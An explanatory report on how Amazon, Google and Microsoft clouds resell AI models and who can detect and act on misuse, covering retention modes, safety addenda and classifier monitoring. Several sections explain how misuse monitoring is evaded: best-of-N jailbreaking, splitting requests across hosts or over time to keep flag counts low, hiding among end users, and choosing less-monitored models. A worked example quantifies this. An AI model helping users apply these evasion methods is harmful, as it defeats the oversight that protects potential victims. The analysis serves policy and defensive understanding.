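# Misuse of AI models sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds: who sees it and who must act

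## How clouds sell other companies' AI models and what each party can see

Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the three largest cloud computing businesses. They rent out computing power and software over the internet and sell access to AI models, including models from other companies. A business can buy access to Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's GPT models directly from the developer. Many businesses buy through a cloud instead, because their staff can log in with existing accounts and the charges go on their existing cloud bill.

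Buying a model through a cloud puts the cloud company between the model's maker and its user. If the user uses the model to plan a fraud or break into a computer network, the evidence may be with the cloud company, the model's maker, or the business whose account sent the requests. Whoever has the evidence may not know how to interpret it and may have no duty to act on it.

Each cloud sells other companies' models through a catalogue service. Amazon's is Amazon Bedrock, part of its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Google's was Vertex AI until 2026, when Google relaunched it as Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (Campus Technology, *Google Intros New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, 2026). Google's documentation often shortens the name to Agent Platform. Microsoft's is Microsoft Foundry, formerly Azure AI Foundry and before that AI Studio. The old names still appear in places. For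 example, the software component that programmers use to call Claude on Google's service has "Vertex" in its name.

### One request, four parties

Suppose a travel agency builds a chat assistant for its website on a Claude model that it accesses through Bedrock. A visitor asks the assistant for a cheap hotel in Lisbon. The agency's software adds its own instructions to the question, and perhaps a list of hotels from a database, then sends it all to Amazon under the agency's account. Amazon checks that the account has permission to use the model. The model produces an answer, automated programs may check the question and answer for signs of abuse, and the answer returns to the visitor through the agency's website. Amazon charges the agency based on the amount of text sent in both directions.

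The visitor here is the end user, the agency is the customer, Amazon is the host and Anthropic is the developer. The content is the prompts sent to the model and the outputs it returns.

Only the agency deals with the visitor, and ten thousand visitors look like one account to Amazon. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes customers like the agency responsible for what their end users type in and for what the model generates in reply.

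### Who runs the model

In the Lisbon example, the host runs a copy of the developer's model on its own machines. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that, on Bedrock, Amazon keeps a separate internal account for each developer's models, installs the models there, and keeps the traffic inside its own network. The developers cannot enter those accounts. Google runs the "Google managed" version of Claude in much the same way, and Larbi and Nardini (2026), two Google Cloud staff, describe managing the chips and keeping regulated data in its region as Google's responsibility. Microsoft also runs many of the models in its catalogue on its own machines.

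Under the second design, the developer runs the model itself and the cloud handles login and billing. AWS (2026) launched a service of this kind, Claude Platform on AWS, on 11 May 2026. The customer's software signs each request with its usual Amazon credentials. An Amazon gateway checks them, creates a token confirming the account's identity, and forwards the token to Anthropic, whose systems run the model and return the answer. Amazon bills the customer for both this service and Bedrock. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Amazon operates the infrastructure and handles the content on Bedrock, while Anthropic does both on Claude Platform.

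Google followed in October 2026, when *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) announced an "Anthropic-managed" version of Claude alongside the existing one. Anthropic already operated Claude in Microsoft's Foundry, so customers can now use Claude run by Anthropic through any of the three clouds.

Where a model runs is a poor guide to which company operates it. Content sent to Claude Platform on AWS leaves Amazon's systems. Google's Anthropic-managed version runs on Google Cloud's computers, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*. One of the Claude options in Foundry runs on Microsoft's computers. Anthropic operates the service in all three cases. The contractual label "data processor" is a better guide. In data protection law, it means a party that handles personal data on another's instructions. Amazon is the processor for Claude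 on Bedrock, and Google is the processor for the Google-managed version. Microsoft states that Anthropic is the processor for Claude in Foundry.

Sometimes the public cannot tell which design applies. OpenAI announced on 21 October 2026 that its models were coming to Google Cloud, starting with a private preview for selected customers. As of the following day, neither company had said who operates the service day to day (Digital Matters, *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA*, 2026).

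Downloaded models fit neither design. Foundry's catalogue includes models that a customer can download and run anywhere, and Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* makes the customer responsible for the data in that case. Neither Microsoft nor the developer then has requests to monitor.

Customers usually choose between the designs for reasons unrelated to misuse. Anthropic steers organisations towards Bedrock if they work under strict American government or health-care rules, or need Amazon to be the only company handling their data. It offers Claude Platform to those who want new features on the day of release. But the choice also determines which company could later investigate the account, so a customer planning misuse could presumably choose on that basis.

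### Who holds which signal

Content is the most obvious evidence of misuse, but other information can also indicate it. A classifier is an automated program that scores each request for signs of a given harm. Scores above some threshold become flags, which can be counted for each account. The account also has a name, an email address, a login history and a means of payment. Any of these can be an abuse signal, and the parties do not all hold the same ones.

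| Signal | Host runs the model | Developer runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Host; the developer normally receives none | Developer |
| Classifier scores and flags | Host | Developer |
| Customer's identity | Host; the developer may get contact details | Host for logins; developer for details given at sign-up |
| Payment details | Host | Host; the developer has usage figures |
| End user's identity | Customer | Customer |

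The word "normally" in the first row matters most for Google Cloud, which can pass logs of requests and responses to certain developers for some of the most capable outside models. Amazon and Microsoft say that when they run a model, its developer does not get the content of requests or responses.

Under its terms for the models it runs, Microsoft doesn't share prompts and outputs with the model's developer. It may, however, give the developer the customer's contact information and transaction details, including how much the customer uses the model, so that the developer can contact the customer about the product. A developer could then know that a firm uses its model heavily without knowing what the firm uses it for.

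In the developer-run design, the developer sees the content and also learns a good deal about the customer. A new customer of Claude Platform on AWS gives Anthropic its organisation's name, type and country, its intended use, and an owner's email address. Amazon keeps the login system and the billing records, so tracing a suspicious request to the people behind it may take both companies. Foundry's responses carry two reference numbers for a similar reason, one for Anthropic's systems and one for Microsoft's. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* asks customers to quote both when they want help investigating a request.

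A company that can "see" content may only process it by machine, or it may also store it or let employees read it. Every party that runs a model has to process the prompts to answer them. Amazon describes Bedrock's general rule as "zero operator access", meaning that its staff cannot get at the content, but it lists exceptions for certain models and for images of child sexual abuse. Anthropic says that by default none of its personnel can read the conversations it retains, and that a small group of approved reviewers can open them only through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag. A company may therefore hold evidence of misuse for weeks before anyone looks at it, if anyone does.

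### When a block tells the developer nothing

Developers build safeguards into their models and into the services around them. They train models to refuse some requests, and classifiers can block others before or during the model's answer. Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos, which fewer customers may use. Fable differs in having extra safeguards, especially against misuse in hacking and biology.

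These safeguards work wherever the model runs, including inside the host's systems. Suppose a Bedrock customer asks Claude Fable for help with an attack and a safeguard stops the request. The customer gets a refusal, and Amazon's systems record which account sent the request. Anthropic receives neither the prompt nor the answer. If Amazon suspects a violation, its published procedure is to email questions to the address on the customer's account, and to suspend access if the customer breaks the terms or does not reply. The procedure does not include notifying the developer, so a developer may never learn who sent the requests its safeguards stopped.

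A blocked attacker may reword the request and try again, leaving a run of refusals followed by a success. Developers would most like to study this sequence, both to judge the customer's intent and to repair the safeguard. In the host-run design, however, the record is held by the host, which did not build the model and may not recognise a new way round its defences.

Developers can have the host turn customers away without seeing any content themselves. For example, Anthropic bars certain resellers from selling its products. If one of them manages a customer's Google billing account, that customer cannot accept the terms or enable Claude, according to Google Cloud's *Request predictions with Claude models*. The host can apply this rule because it knows who the customer is, but a rule about what customers do with the model is harder for a developer to apply without seeing the content.

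### Misuse that no single request reveals

A safeguard that checks one request at a time will miss an attack whose individual steps look harmless. *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic's explanation of why it keeps content from its most capable models, gives examples of such attacks. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through.

 

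A curious student could send any one of those prompts, but not the long series. Anthropic's other examples are state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, where criminals steal files and demand money to keep them private. Either kind of campaign may consist of requests that thousands of honest customers also make, such as writing a small program, summarising a document or translating an email.

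Seeing the series requires someone to keep the earlier requests, or a record of them, until the later ones arrive. That conflicts with zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider, with stated exceptions, does not store content after answering a request. Businesses with confidential material often insist on this arrangement. Under the strictest setting in AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon does not write requests or responses to lasting storage or share them with the model's developer. On Google Cloud, prompt logging for outside models is off by default.

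Providers can still check individual requests under zero data retention. A classifier can score a prompt as it arrives and block it without storing anything, and Microsoft's content filter screens prompts and outputs in real time for models that keep no copy of either. But without stored data, the provider cannot compare today's prompt with last week's, run a better classifier over old traffic, or have a person read what triggered a flag. For this reason, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention on every platform since 9 June 2026 for the highly capable models it calls Covered Models, though it exempts some eligible organisations.

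### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a classifier flags 1% of ordinary requests and 3% of an attacker's. The attacker words the requests carefully, so most of them pass, and a single flag is weak evidence of misuse.

The attacker sends 300 requests. A party that sees them all expects 9 flags, compared with 3 from 300 ordinary requests. Ordinary use produces 9 or more flags only about 0.4% of the time, so a count of 9 is a good reason to look closer.

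Now the attacker splits the requests evenly over three hosts. Each host sees 100 requests and expects 3 flags, where ordinary use would produce 1. The ratio is still three to one, but small counts vary a lot by chance, so ordinary use produces 3 or more flags about 8% of the time.

These percentages come from the binomial distribution. If each of *n* requests has a probability *p* of being flagged, the chance of exactly *i* flags is C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* requests out of *n*. Adding up the chances gives 0.4% for 9 or more flags in 300 requests and 8% for 3 or more flags in 100 requests, both with *p* = 0.01.

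The gap means that people have to review more innocent customers. If 10,000 ordinary customers send 300 requests each, a party that sees every request and reviews anyone with at least 9 flags would review about 40 of them. A single host that sees 100 requests from each of 10,000 ordinary customers, and uses a threshold of 3, would review about 800. Raising the host's threshold to 5 would cut that to about 0.3% of ordinary customers, but the host would then catch the attacker only 18% of the time, compared with about 55% for the party with the full view. The chance that at least one of the three hosts catches the attacker is 45%, but that host would have seen only a third of the campaign, and the attacker could continue at the others.

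The arithmetic assumes that flags are independent, so that one flag does not make the next more likely. In real traffic, flags cluster. A security company that tests its clients' defences will draw flags constantly, and a program that repeatedly sends the same template may draw a flag every time or never. High counts from innocent customers are therefore more common than 0.4% suggests, and a sensible reviewer would compare an account with others in the same line of work.

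The example also depends on somebody being able to link the attacker's accounts. A developer that runs its own model behind all three clouds is best placed to do this, since it receives the content from all of them. But a customer who signs up for Claude Platform on AWS gets a new Anthropic organisation, separate from any the company already has. Anthropic would have to connect the accounts by matching names, email addresses or usage patterns, because the clouds hold the payment details that would help.

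Spreading the requests over time has a similar effect to spreading them over hosts. If a provider deletes everything after 30 days, an attacker who spreads the 300 requests over 90 days leaves only about 100 of them on file at a time. Anthropic reduces this problem by keeping flagged content longer.

The example requires only a running count of flags for each account, which a provider could in principle keep without reading the prompts or retaining the content. In Foundry, Anthropic stores classifier scores and identifiers separately from prompts and answers. But a count would not show whether a user is a burglar or a locksmith, and a provider would have to compare the wording of prompts to spot hundreds of variations on one.

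An attacker can also hide among a customer's other end users. Adding the 300 hostile requests to 30,000 ordinary ones from the same account raises the expected number of flags from 300 to 309. Chance alone moves that total by about 17 in either direction, so the extra 9 would not stand out. The customer knows which end user sent each request, but the host and the developer need its help to tell them apart. Google has begun to ask for that help with its own models. A release note of 11 November 2026, which Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Updates & Release Notes* reproduces, introduced a label that lets customers mark each request to Gemini or the video model Veo with an identifier for the end user behind it.

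## Amazon Bedrock: from automated checks to review by Amazon staff

Model developers cannot access the accounts in which Amazon runs their models. Until June 2026, Amazon was therefore the only company besides the customer that could look for misuse on Bedrock, and it relied on automated checks. On 9 June, it began requiring customers of a new Anthropic model to let Amazon send their content to Anthropic. By 1 September, it had replaced that requirement with one under which Amazon's own staff may read the content and Anthropic does not receive it.

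### What Amazon could detect and pass on in May

Three clauses in the AWS Service Terms dated 11 May mattered most for misuse (AWS, 2026). Clause 50.12.1 classed outside developers' models as "Third-Party Content" and bound customers to the terms attached to each model. Customers who used Claude on Bedrock therefore accepted Anthropic's rules, although Anthropic could not see whether they complied.

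Under clause 50.12.2, customers agreed that Amazon "may use automated abuse detection mechanisms" to find harmful content, including possible breaches of its own policies or the developer's. The word "may" permitted these checks but did not require them. The clause did not mention human review, and the only follow-up it described was for apparent child sexual abuse material, which Amazon could report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American body that collects such reports, or to another authority.

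For other findings, Amazon could ask the customer for information about their content. A general clause (1.3) required customers to provide what Amazon reasonably requested to verify compliance, but this information would come from the customer suspected of misuse.

Clause 50.12.5 let Amazon share information about a customer's use of a model with the model's developer, but not the customer's content. Amazon's terms treat outputs as the customer's content, so Amazon could not share prompts or answers. Amazon did not list what it could share. The number of requests and the dates of use would clearly qualify. A count of flags arguably would too, since it reproduces nothing the customer wrote, though a customer might object that Amazon derived it from content. Clause 1.21 excludes resource names and tags from the definition of content, so Amazon might also have been able to share the name a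 customer gave to a project.

Suppose an account was flagged forty times in a week for requests about malicious software. Amazon could have told Anthropic how heavily the account used Claude and, on a generous reading, how often it was flagged. Amazon could not have shown Anthropic any of the requests.

Amazon later specified one use of this channel. Under clause 50.12.5.1, which it added on 16 June, Amazon notifies Anthropic of metadata in requests from certain Anthropic products, such as the programming tool Claude Code, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). The stated purpose is to let Anthropic attribute usage to its products. Although this is unrelated to safety, it means that Anthropic routinely receives some information about Bedrock traffic.

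### Two rewrites in nine days

Amazon rewrote the detection clause on 1 June, shortly before the new model came out. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms and compares successive versions, recorded the wording. Bedrock could now store inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, solely to detect violations. Amazon also removed the word "automated" and allowed a person to read flagged content, but only to check whether apparent child sexual abuse material had been correctly identified.

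Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed Claude Fable 5 from its release on 9 June, so Anthropic's retention rule, which is meant to catch misuse spread over many requests, also applied to it on Bedrock. Bedrock's customers were used to the developer seeing nothing, and Amazon needed their permission to change that.

AWS asked for that permission in its launch post, which told customers to change their data retention mode to `provider_data_share` before they could use Fable 5. This mode let Bedrock keep their content and share it with the model's developer, Anthropic, which required 30 days' retention and human review. Amazon warned that, once a customer had opted in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". Future models of similar or higher capability would have the same retention requirement. The web console had no button for the setting, so an administrator had to send a command.

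Amazon revised its terms again that day. The 9 June version limited storage to models on a published list and, for those models, changed "may store" to "stores". Customers now agreed that Amazon could review inputs and outputs whenever it detected a potential violation of any kind. Under a new clause, 50.12.2.2, customers using certain Anthropic models had to consent to the transfer of content and associated metadata to Anthropic for abuse detection. By consenting, a customer instructed Amazon to make the transfer, and Anthropic would process the data under its own data processing agreement.

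The June terms thus allowed both Anthropic and Amazon to read customer content. Public attention went to Anthropic's permission, but only Amazon's right to review potential violations, added in the same revision, remains.

Even with full sharing, Anthropic would not have seen every answer customers received. When Fable 5's safeguards declined a request about hacking or biology, the customer could get an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead. AWS said in its mid-June documentation that the older model's data rules applied to this second step and that Anthropic would not receive the Opus answer. Anthropic could presumably still have seen the original request to Fable 5.

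### The objection from customers

Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued against the new setting in an article for Securosis. He said Bedrock's entire value came from being a neutral intermediary between companies and model developers, which let customers use Claude without trusting Anthropic with their data. Without that protection, he wrote, Bedrock was "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features".

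Part of his argument was that customers would face legal work because Anthropic would become a sub-processor, a company that handles personal data for the company the customer hired. A customer would have to amend its data agreements, update its list of sub-processors and review its legal basis for each use of the model. Customers would have to do this even if Anthropic did nothing improper with the data. For example, a bank that has promised its clients that only Amazon handles their records breaks that promise as soon as someone else can read them.

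Farris also raised the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. Because Amazon is American, European customers' content on Bedrock was already exposed to such demands, and sharing it would only have given the authorities a second American company to approach.

Farris's complaint about the launch is harder to answer, because Amazon gave security teams no warning. Anyone with a suitable access key could change the setting for a whole account with one command. If they used the newer of Bedrock's two entry points, Amazon logged the change under a different name from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a team watching the usual logs could miss it. Amazon had designed a rule to let administrators forbid sharing across an organisation, but according to Farris it had not published the instructions when the launch post went out.

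InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* collected reactions from Reddit. A German practitioner called the requirement a "deal breaker" and expected many German and European companies to feel the same. Someone who handled health data asked whether Anthropic would sign a business associate agreement, the contract that American law requires before an outside company may handle patients' records. That customer used Bedrock because it had such an agreement with Amazon. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic wanted the data for safety checks and not to train its next model, but accepted that health and finance companies still had a problem.

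The forum posts show why a customer with nothing to hide might refuse the setting, which makes it harder to treat a refusal as a sign of misuse. There are too few posts to tell how many customers refused.

Amazon could fairly reply that the change was optional and covered only the new models. A customer who did nothing kept the old arrangement but lost access to Fable 5. But the disagreement is not only about consent. The isolation that Farris valued also kept Anthropic from seeing criminals' requests, and Amazon could not remove it for criminals alone because nobody knows in advance which customers are criminals.

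### The move to Amazon's own reviewers

The replacement, a mode called `aws_review`, came with the next model, Claude Fable 5.1, which AWS (2026) announced on 1 September. The mode lets Amazon keep content and have its own staff read it, without sharing any of it with the developer.

The change cannot have come before July. Fable 5 was off Bedrock from 12 June to 1 July because of an American export-control order. Classmethod, a Japanese technology company that resells Anthropic's products, found that on 5 July the model still accepted only the `provider_data_share` mode (*I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock*, 2026). Amazon's terms of 20 August still had the clause on transferring content to Anthropic. According to ConductAtlas (2026), the 1 September version did not. Amazon kept its right to review potential violations.

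In a second test, reported in Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a real account was still on `provider_data_share`, where it had been since 9 June. The tester changed it to `aws_review` on 1 September and then used the new model. On 7 September AWS (2026) described `aws_review` as new and the older mode as "legacy". AWS gave no reason for the change, though the new mode clearly addresses the main complaint.

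Amazon began applying `aws_review` to Fable 5.1 on 1 September. It now applies `aws_review` to the original Fable 5 as well, but the record does not show exactly when this began. It could have been any time between 5 July and early September.

### How the retention modes work

Amazon's modes work as permissions rather than instructions about what to store. Each model requires a certain level of permission, and Bedrock rejects requests to that model from customers who have not granted it.

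AWS ranks the four modes from least to most permissive:

`none` < `default` < `aws_review` < `provider_data_share`

Under `none`, Amazon stores no content. Under `default`, it follows the model's policy and may keep content for safety purposes, but does not share any with the developer. Under `aws_review`, the customer also permits Amazon's staff to read the content Amazon keeps. The top mode, `provider_data_share`, once authorised sharing with the developer. Amazon still accepts this mode from customers who set it earlier, but now treats their content the same as under `aws_review`.

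When a request arrives, Bedrock first determines which mode applies. A customer can set a mode for a single project or for its whole account in a given region, such as Northern Virginia or Stockholm. Bedrock uses the project's setting if there is one, then the account's setting for that region, and if neither is set, the model's default.

Bedrock then compares the customer's mode with the lowest mode the model accepts. If the customer's mode ranks lower, the request fails with an error. Otherwise, the model answers, and the model's requirement determines what Amazon keeps for safety purposes. The table shows the outcome for three kinds of model.

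| Customer's mode | Model that accepts `none`, such as Claude Opus 4.8 | Model that needs at least `default` | Model that needs `aws_review`, such as Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `none` | Answers; Amazon keeps nothing | Refuses | Refuses |
| `default` | Answers; Amazon keeps nothing | Answers; Amazon keeps content | Refuses |
| `aws_review` | Answers; Amazon keeps nothing | Answers; Amazon keeps content | Answers; Amazon keeps content for up to 30 days and may read it |
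| `provider_data_share` | Answers; Amazon keeps nothing | Answers; Amazon keeps content | Answers; Amazon keeps content for up to 30 days and may read it |

The last two rows are identical, which is why Amazon calls the bottom one legacy.

For example, a hospital group could set its account to `none` and create one project with `aws_review` for a research team. The team could then use Fable 5.2, and Amazon would keep those requests and answers for up to 30 days. If the team sent a request to Opus 4.8 from the same project, Amazon would keep nothing. Everyone else in the group would get an error if they tried to use Fable 5.2. This separation works only through Bedrock's newer entry point, because the older one has no projects and applies the account's setting to everyone.

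The group's administrators can also stop staff from changing the setting. One of Amazon's sample rules allows only the `none` mode. Another allows storage by Amazon but forbids human review, so staff can't use the Fable models.

Customers have less control over where the stored content sits. If Amazon routes a request to another region for processing, it stores the content there. Classmethod's September test found only two routing options for Fable 5.1, one within a broad area such as the United States and one global. A customer with strict rules on location would be able to restrict storage to a broad area, but not to a single region.

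The design ties storage to the model's capability, regardless of who the customer is. Someone who can do the harm they intend with Opus 4.8 can choose `none`, leaving Amazon no stored content to examine later. Anthropic presumably accepts this because it considers the older models less dangerous. As an exception, some eligible customers can also use `none` with the Fable models, at the top of the range, through a scheme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

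### Whether Anthropic received content over the summer

Fable 5 was available on Bedrock for three days in June and throughout July and August before the new mode appeared. During those roughly nine weeks, customers had authorised Amazon to send their content to Anthropic. The public record does not show whether Amazon ever sent any.

Amazon's statements in June are the best evidence that the transfer happened. In its launch post, Amazon warned that data would leave its boundary. In its mid-June documentation, it described prompts and answers as "shared with Anthropic and retained for up to 30 days". Amazon had no obvious reason to alarm its customers about a transfer that would not happen.

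But in a second notice on launch day, AWS (2026) promised that Bedrock "keeps your data within AWS infrastructure". Anthropic, as the supposed recipient, should have known whether the data left AWS, and its account was closer to the second notice. In the version of its retention article that was online in July, it told Bedrock customers that retained data "stays in AWS".

Farris noticed the conflict at the time. To reconcile the two statements, he suggested that the content might be stored on Amazon's side, where Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers would read it. That would fit Anthropic's wording, which covers where the data is but not who can open it. It fits less well with Amazon's warning about its "security boundary", and neither company had confirmed it when he wrote.

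Amazon's current documentation does not make clear whether a feature for sharing content with developers was never built or has been switched off. It describes `provider_data_share` as a permission "that is not exercised" and says that Bedrock does not share content with developers "today". It also says that such sharing is "not supported", which could mean either.

Any single phrase in the June documentation is weak evidence, because the documentation described a newly launched system and contradicted itself elsewhere. According to one passage, Amazon kept the content of Opus 4.8 requests. According to another, it did not keep an Opus 4.8 answer given in place of a Fable one.

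If Anthropic received content and followed its 30-day rule, it would have deleted the last of it around the start of October, except for anything its systems had flagged or the law required it to keep. A customer who needs to know for certain would have to ask the two companies.

### What changes when Amazon does the reading

For a regulated customer, `aws_review` removes most of the difficulty that Farris described. Amazon already handled the content to run the model, so the review gives no new company access to it. A customer with an agreement covering health data on AWS no longer has to ask whether safety review requires a second agreement with Anthropic.

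It does not restore the situation in May, though. Amazon staff may now read a customer's prompts, and Amazon gives two descriptions of when. Under its terms, Amazon may review content if it detects a potential violation. Under its documentation on modes, content for models such as Fable 5 "may be reviewed by AWS on any request". The second description would allow spot checks of customers who had not been flagged. Spot checks would help to catch misuse that classifiers miss, but a law firm or hospital would most want to know about them. Anthropic says that it records every access by its own reviewers in a log they cannot alter. Amazon's page on the modes gives no such detail about its staff.

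Users of Amazon's other products may come under the same review. Under the 1 September terms, Amazon may keep and read the inputs and outputs of users who select certain models in Kiro, its AI programming tool.

Amazon's advantage as a reviewer is that it knows the account. Suppose two customers each send two hundred requests about breaking into a particular kind of server, but one opened its account yesterday and the other sells security testing and has rented computers from Amazon for ten years. Their prompts might look the same, and the account history would help a reviewer tell them apart more than rereading the prompts would. Under the June terms, Anthropic would have received the content with "associated metadata", which may not have included that history. Amazon also controls the account, so it can act on what it concludes.

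Amazon is likely to know less about the model than Anthropic does. A reviewer reading a long answer about a virus has to decide whether it repeats a textbook or gives real help to someone making a weapon. Anthropic tests whether its models give such help and designs its safeguards around the results. Amazon's reviewers have to apply both Anthropic's rules and Amazon's own to a model they did not build.

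Some misuse can be recognised without special knowledge of Claude. Anyone who sees hundreds of near-identical prompts from one account together can tell that they are an attack, and a fraudster's batch of fake invoices can also be recognised without such knowledge. Misuse is harder to recognise when the danger lies in technical detail or the customer has found a new way past the safeguards.

Amazon can find such a weakness. Its researchers reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards in June, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), which relays Anthropic's account. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The two companies apparently did this without exchanging any customer's content.

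That is encouraging, but those researchers had found the technique themselves and were free to describe it in full. When a customer finds a technique that works smoothly, it may never raise a flag, and Amazon's reviewers may have no reason to look. If a reviewer does spot it, the prompt that worked is the customer's content, and `aws_review` does not allow Amazon to send it to Anthropic. Amazon could probably describe the technique in general terms or recreate it with a prompt of its own. Customers' terms with Amazon don't clearly forbid this, but they don't require it either. Until somebody tells Anthropic, the same technique may keep working against Claude on Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

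The time limit could also cause problems. Anthropic's policy is to keep content from Covered Models for at least 30 days, and longer if it is part of a safety investigation. Amazon's terms allow it to keep content for up to 30 days, or longer only if the law requires it. Read literally, the two agree only if Amazon keeps everything for exactly 30 days, and they conflict when an investigation needs more time. A reviewer who became suspicious on day 29 would have one day left to read the earliest requests.

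The terms also don't oblige Amazon to read anything. Amazon tells customers that Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access to the Fable models, so Amazon has presumably agreed with Anthropic to do some. But it has agreed with customers only that it "may" review. A company harmed by a Bedrock customer's attack could point to Amazon's right to read the attacker's prompts, but Amazon doesn't promise in the Service Terms that anyone will read them.

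## Google Cloud: a safety addendum for outside models

Amazon no longer asks Bedrock customers to let it send their content to Anthropic, but Google still has a similar requirement. According to Google Cloud's documentation in late November 2026, customers who want to use the version of Claude Fable 5 that Google runs must turn on data sharing with Anthropic and accept an extra contract, the Advanced AI Safety Addendum. The addendum lets Google keep every prompt and answer for up to 30 days. Most models Google sells have neither condition.

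### Three levels of monitoring

How closely Google monitors a customer depends on the model and on the customer's contract. Smaller customers typically accept Google's standard terms online, while large companies often negotiate a Google Cloud Master Agreement.

| | Google's ordinary models | Google Frontier Models | Outside models designated Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Google logs | Prompts, if a classifier detects suspicious activity | Prompts and responses | All prompts and responses |
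| For how long | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days, inside the customer's environment | Up to 30 days, outside the customer's account |
| Whether people may read it | Yes, flagged prompts | Yes, flagged prompts, but only for customers on the online terms | Yes |
| Who is exempt | Customers with a Master Agreement, by default | Customers with a Master Agreement, from human review only | Projects with an approved exemption |

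In October 2024, Google Cloud added the clause that covers its ordinary monitoring to its online terms. Classifiers check the traffic, and if they detect something that needs investigating, Google may log the customer's prompts. If someone sends an ordinary Gemini model 200 variants of a forbidden prompt and the 150th triggers a classifier, Google's reviewer may get that prompt and the later ones, but probably not the first 149. The reviewer won't get any of the model's answers, and may never find out if an early variant worked. If the sender's company has a Master Agreement, Google logs nothing by default.

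The same 200 prompts sent to Claude Fable would leave a complete record, including the model's replies, regardless of which contract the customer had signed. But Google would delete that record sooner, within 30 days.

For its Frontier Models, its label for certain Gemini models, Google also turns prompts into anonymised "shingles". In computing, a shingle is a short run of consecutive words. "How do I open a locked door" contains five three-word shingles, four of which also appear in "How do I open a locked window". Comparing shingles takes little computing power and can find near-identical prompts, such as the hundreds of variants in a best-of-N attack, without a person reading any of them. Google has not published how long its shingles are or how much overlap it treats as suspicious.

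Google says this logging is consistent with zero data retention for Master Agreement customers, because the logs are in the customer's own environment and Google's staff are not allowed to read them. This is a loose use of the term, since the content can still exist for 30 days.

It is also hard to tell which Gemini models count as Frontier Models. The monitoring documentation names only one, a version of Gemini 4 Argon for cybersecurity work. But Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* put Gemini 4 Neon under the same terms on 18 November. Five days later, they put Neon's cybersecurity version under a different section of the terms, as a "Google Frontier Cyber Model". The monitoring documentation does not explain that category.

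### Which outside models are in scope

The Advanced AI label covers models from two outside developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. It applies to every version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable and of OpenAI's GPT Astra, GPT Sol, GPT Terra and GPT Luna. It also applies to Claude Opus from version 4.7 onward and Claude Sonnet from version 5 onward, but only when a customer uses them within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, a scheme for vetted security professionals.

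Google's invite-only preview of OpenAI's models in October consisted of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026). All three are Advanced AI, so the addendum applied even to companies only testing them.

Much of the catalogue falls outside all three regimes. Google's documentation now limits the ordinary regime to Google's own models, so it describes no abuse logging for Claude Haiku 5.5, xAI's Grok 4.7, Meta's Muse Wonder or everyday use of Claude Opus 5.5. As on Bedrock, someone planning misuse can avoid the extra monitoring by choosing one of those models.

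### What the customer agrees to

Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last modified on 30 July 2026, amends the customer's existing agreement with Google. Customers accept it separately for each project, the unit in which Google Cloud groups a customer's software and permissions. Whoever accepts it must confirm that they have authority to bind their organisation. They must also hold a particular permission, which comes with the administrator role for Google's AI platform and which companies can withhold from their staff. An administrator can accept the addendum without a lawyer's approval, but each acceptance commits only one project, whereas on Bedrock it could commit a whole account.

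Accepting the addendum covers everything in the project that Google designates as Advanced AI, including models the customer had no interest in at the time. A team that accepted it in August to use Fable had also accepted it for OpenAI's models, which arrived in October. Google promises 30 days' notice before it applies the label to a feature that is already generally available, so it can apparently launch a new model under the label without notice.

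The main clause is written as an instruction from the customer because Google is the customer's data processor. It tells Google to store prompts and outputs outside the customer's account for up to 30 days. The customer's administrators presumably cannot inspect or delete logs kept there. They also cannot protect the logs with the customer's own encryption keys, which some businesses use so they can cut off a cloud company's access. Google keeps the logs in the region the customer chose for the project, and its promise not to train models on customers' data still applies.

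During those 30 days, Google may review the content with automated tools or, "as necessary", have authorised personnel read it. It may also aggregate data, which would let it look for patterns across many requests. The addendum doesn't restrict human reviewers to flagged content, though Google's documentation describes a narrower practice in which employees assess flagged prompts.

All this must be solely for "safe and compliant use" of Advanced AI, which includes enforcing Google's own policies and "any other contract terms such as use restrictions". Those terms include the developer's rules, and Google confirms that it uses the monitoring to enforce Anthropic's terms. The wording is broad enough to cover a commercial restriction as well as a ban on malicious software, so "safety addendum" is a slightly narrow label.

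Google must automatically delete the content after processing it for this purpose. Like Amazon's terms, the addendum has no extension for an investigation still open on day 30.

Google also sells through resellers, so it may not have a direct contract with the company that uses the model. A reseller that accepts the addendum must put equivalent obligations into its contract with each buyer and give Google the right to enforce them directly. Google can then review the buyer's prompts even though the buyer never accepted anything in Google's console. In July, Google also clarified its partner terms on dealing with abuse by these buyers.

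The duty goes no further than resale, so if the travel agency from the earlier example built its chat assistant on Fable, the addendum would not require it to tell visitors that Google's staff might read their questions.

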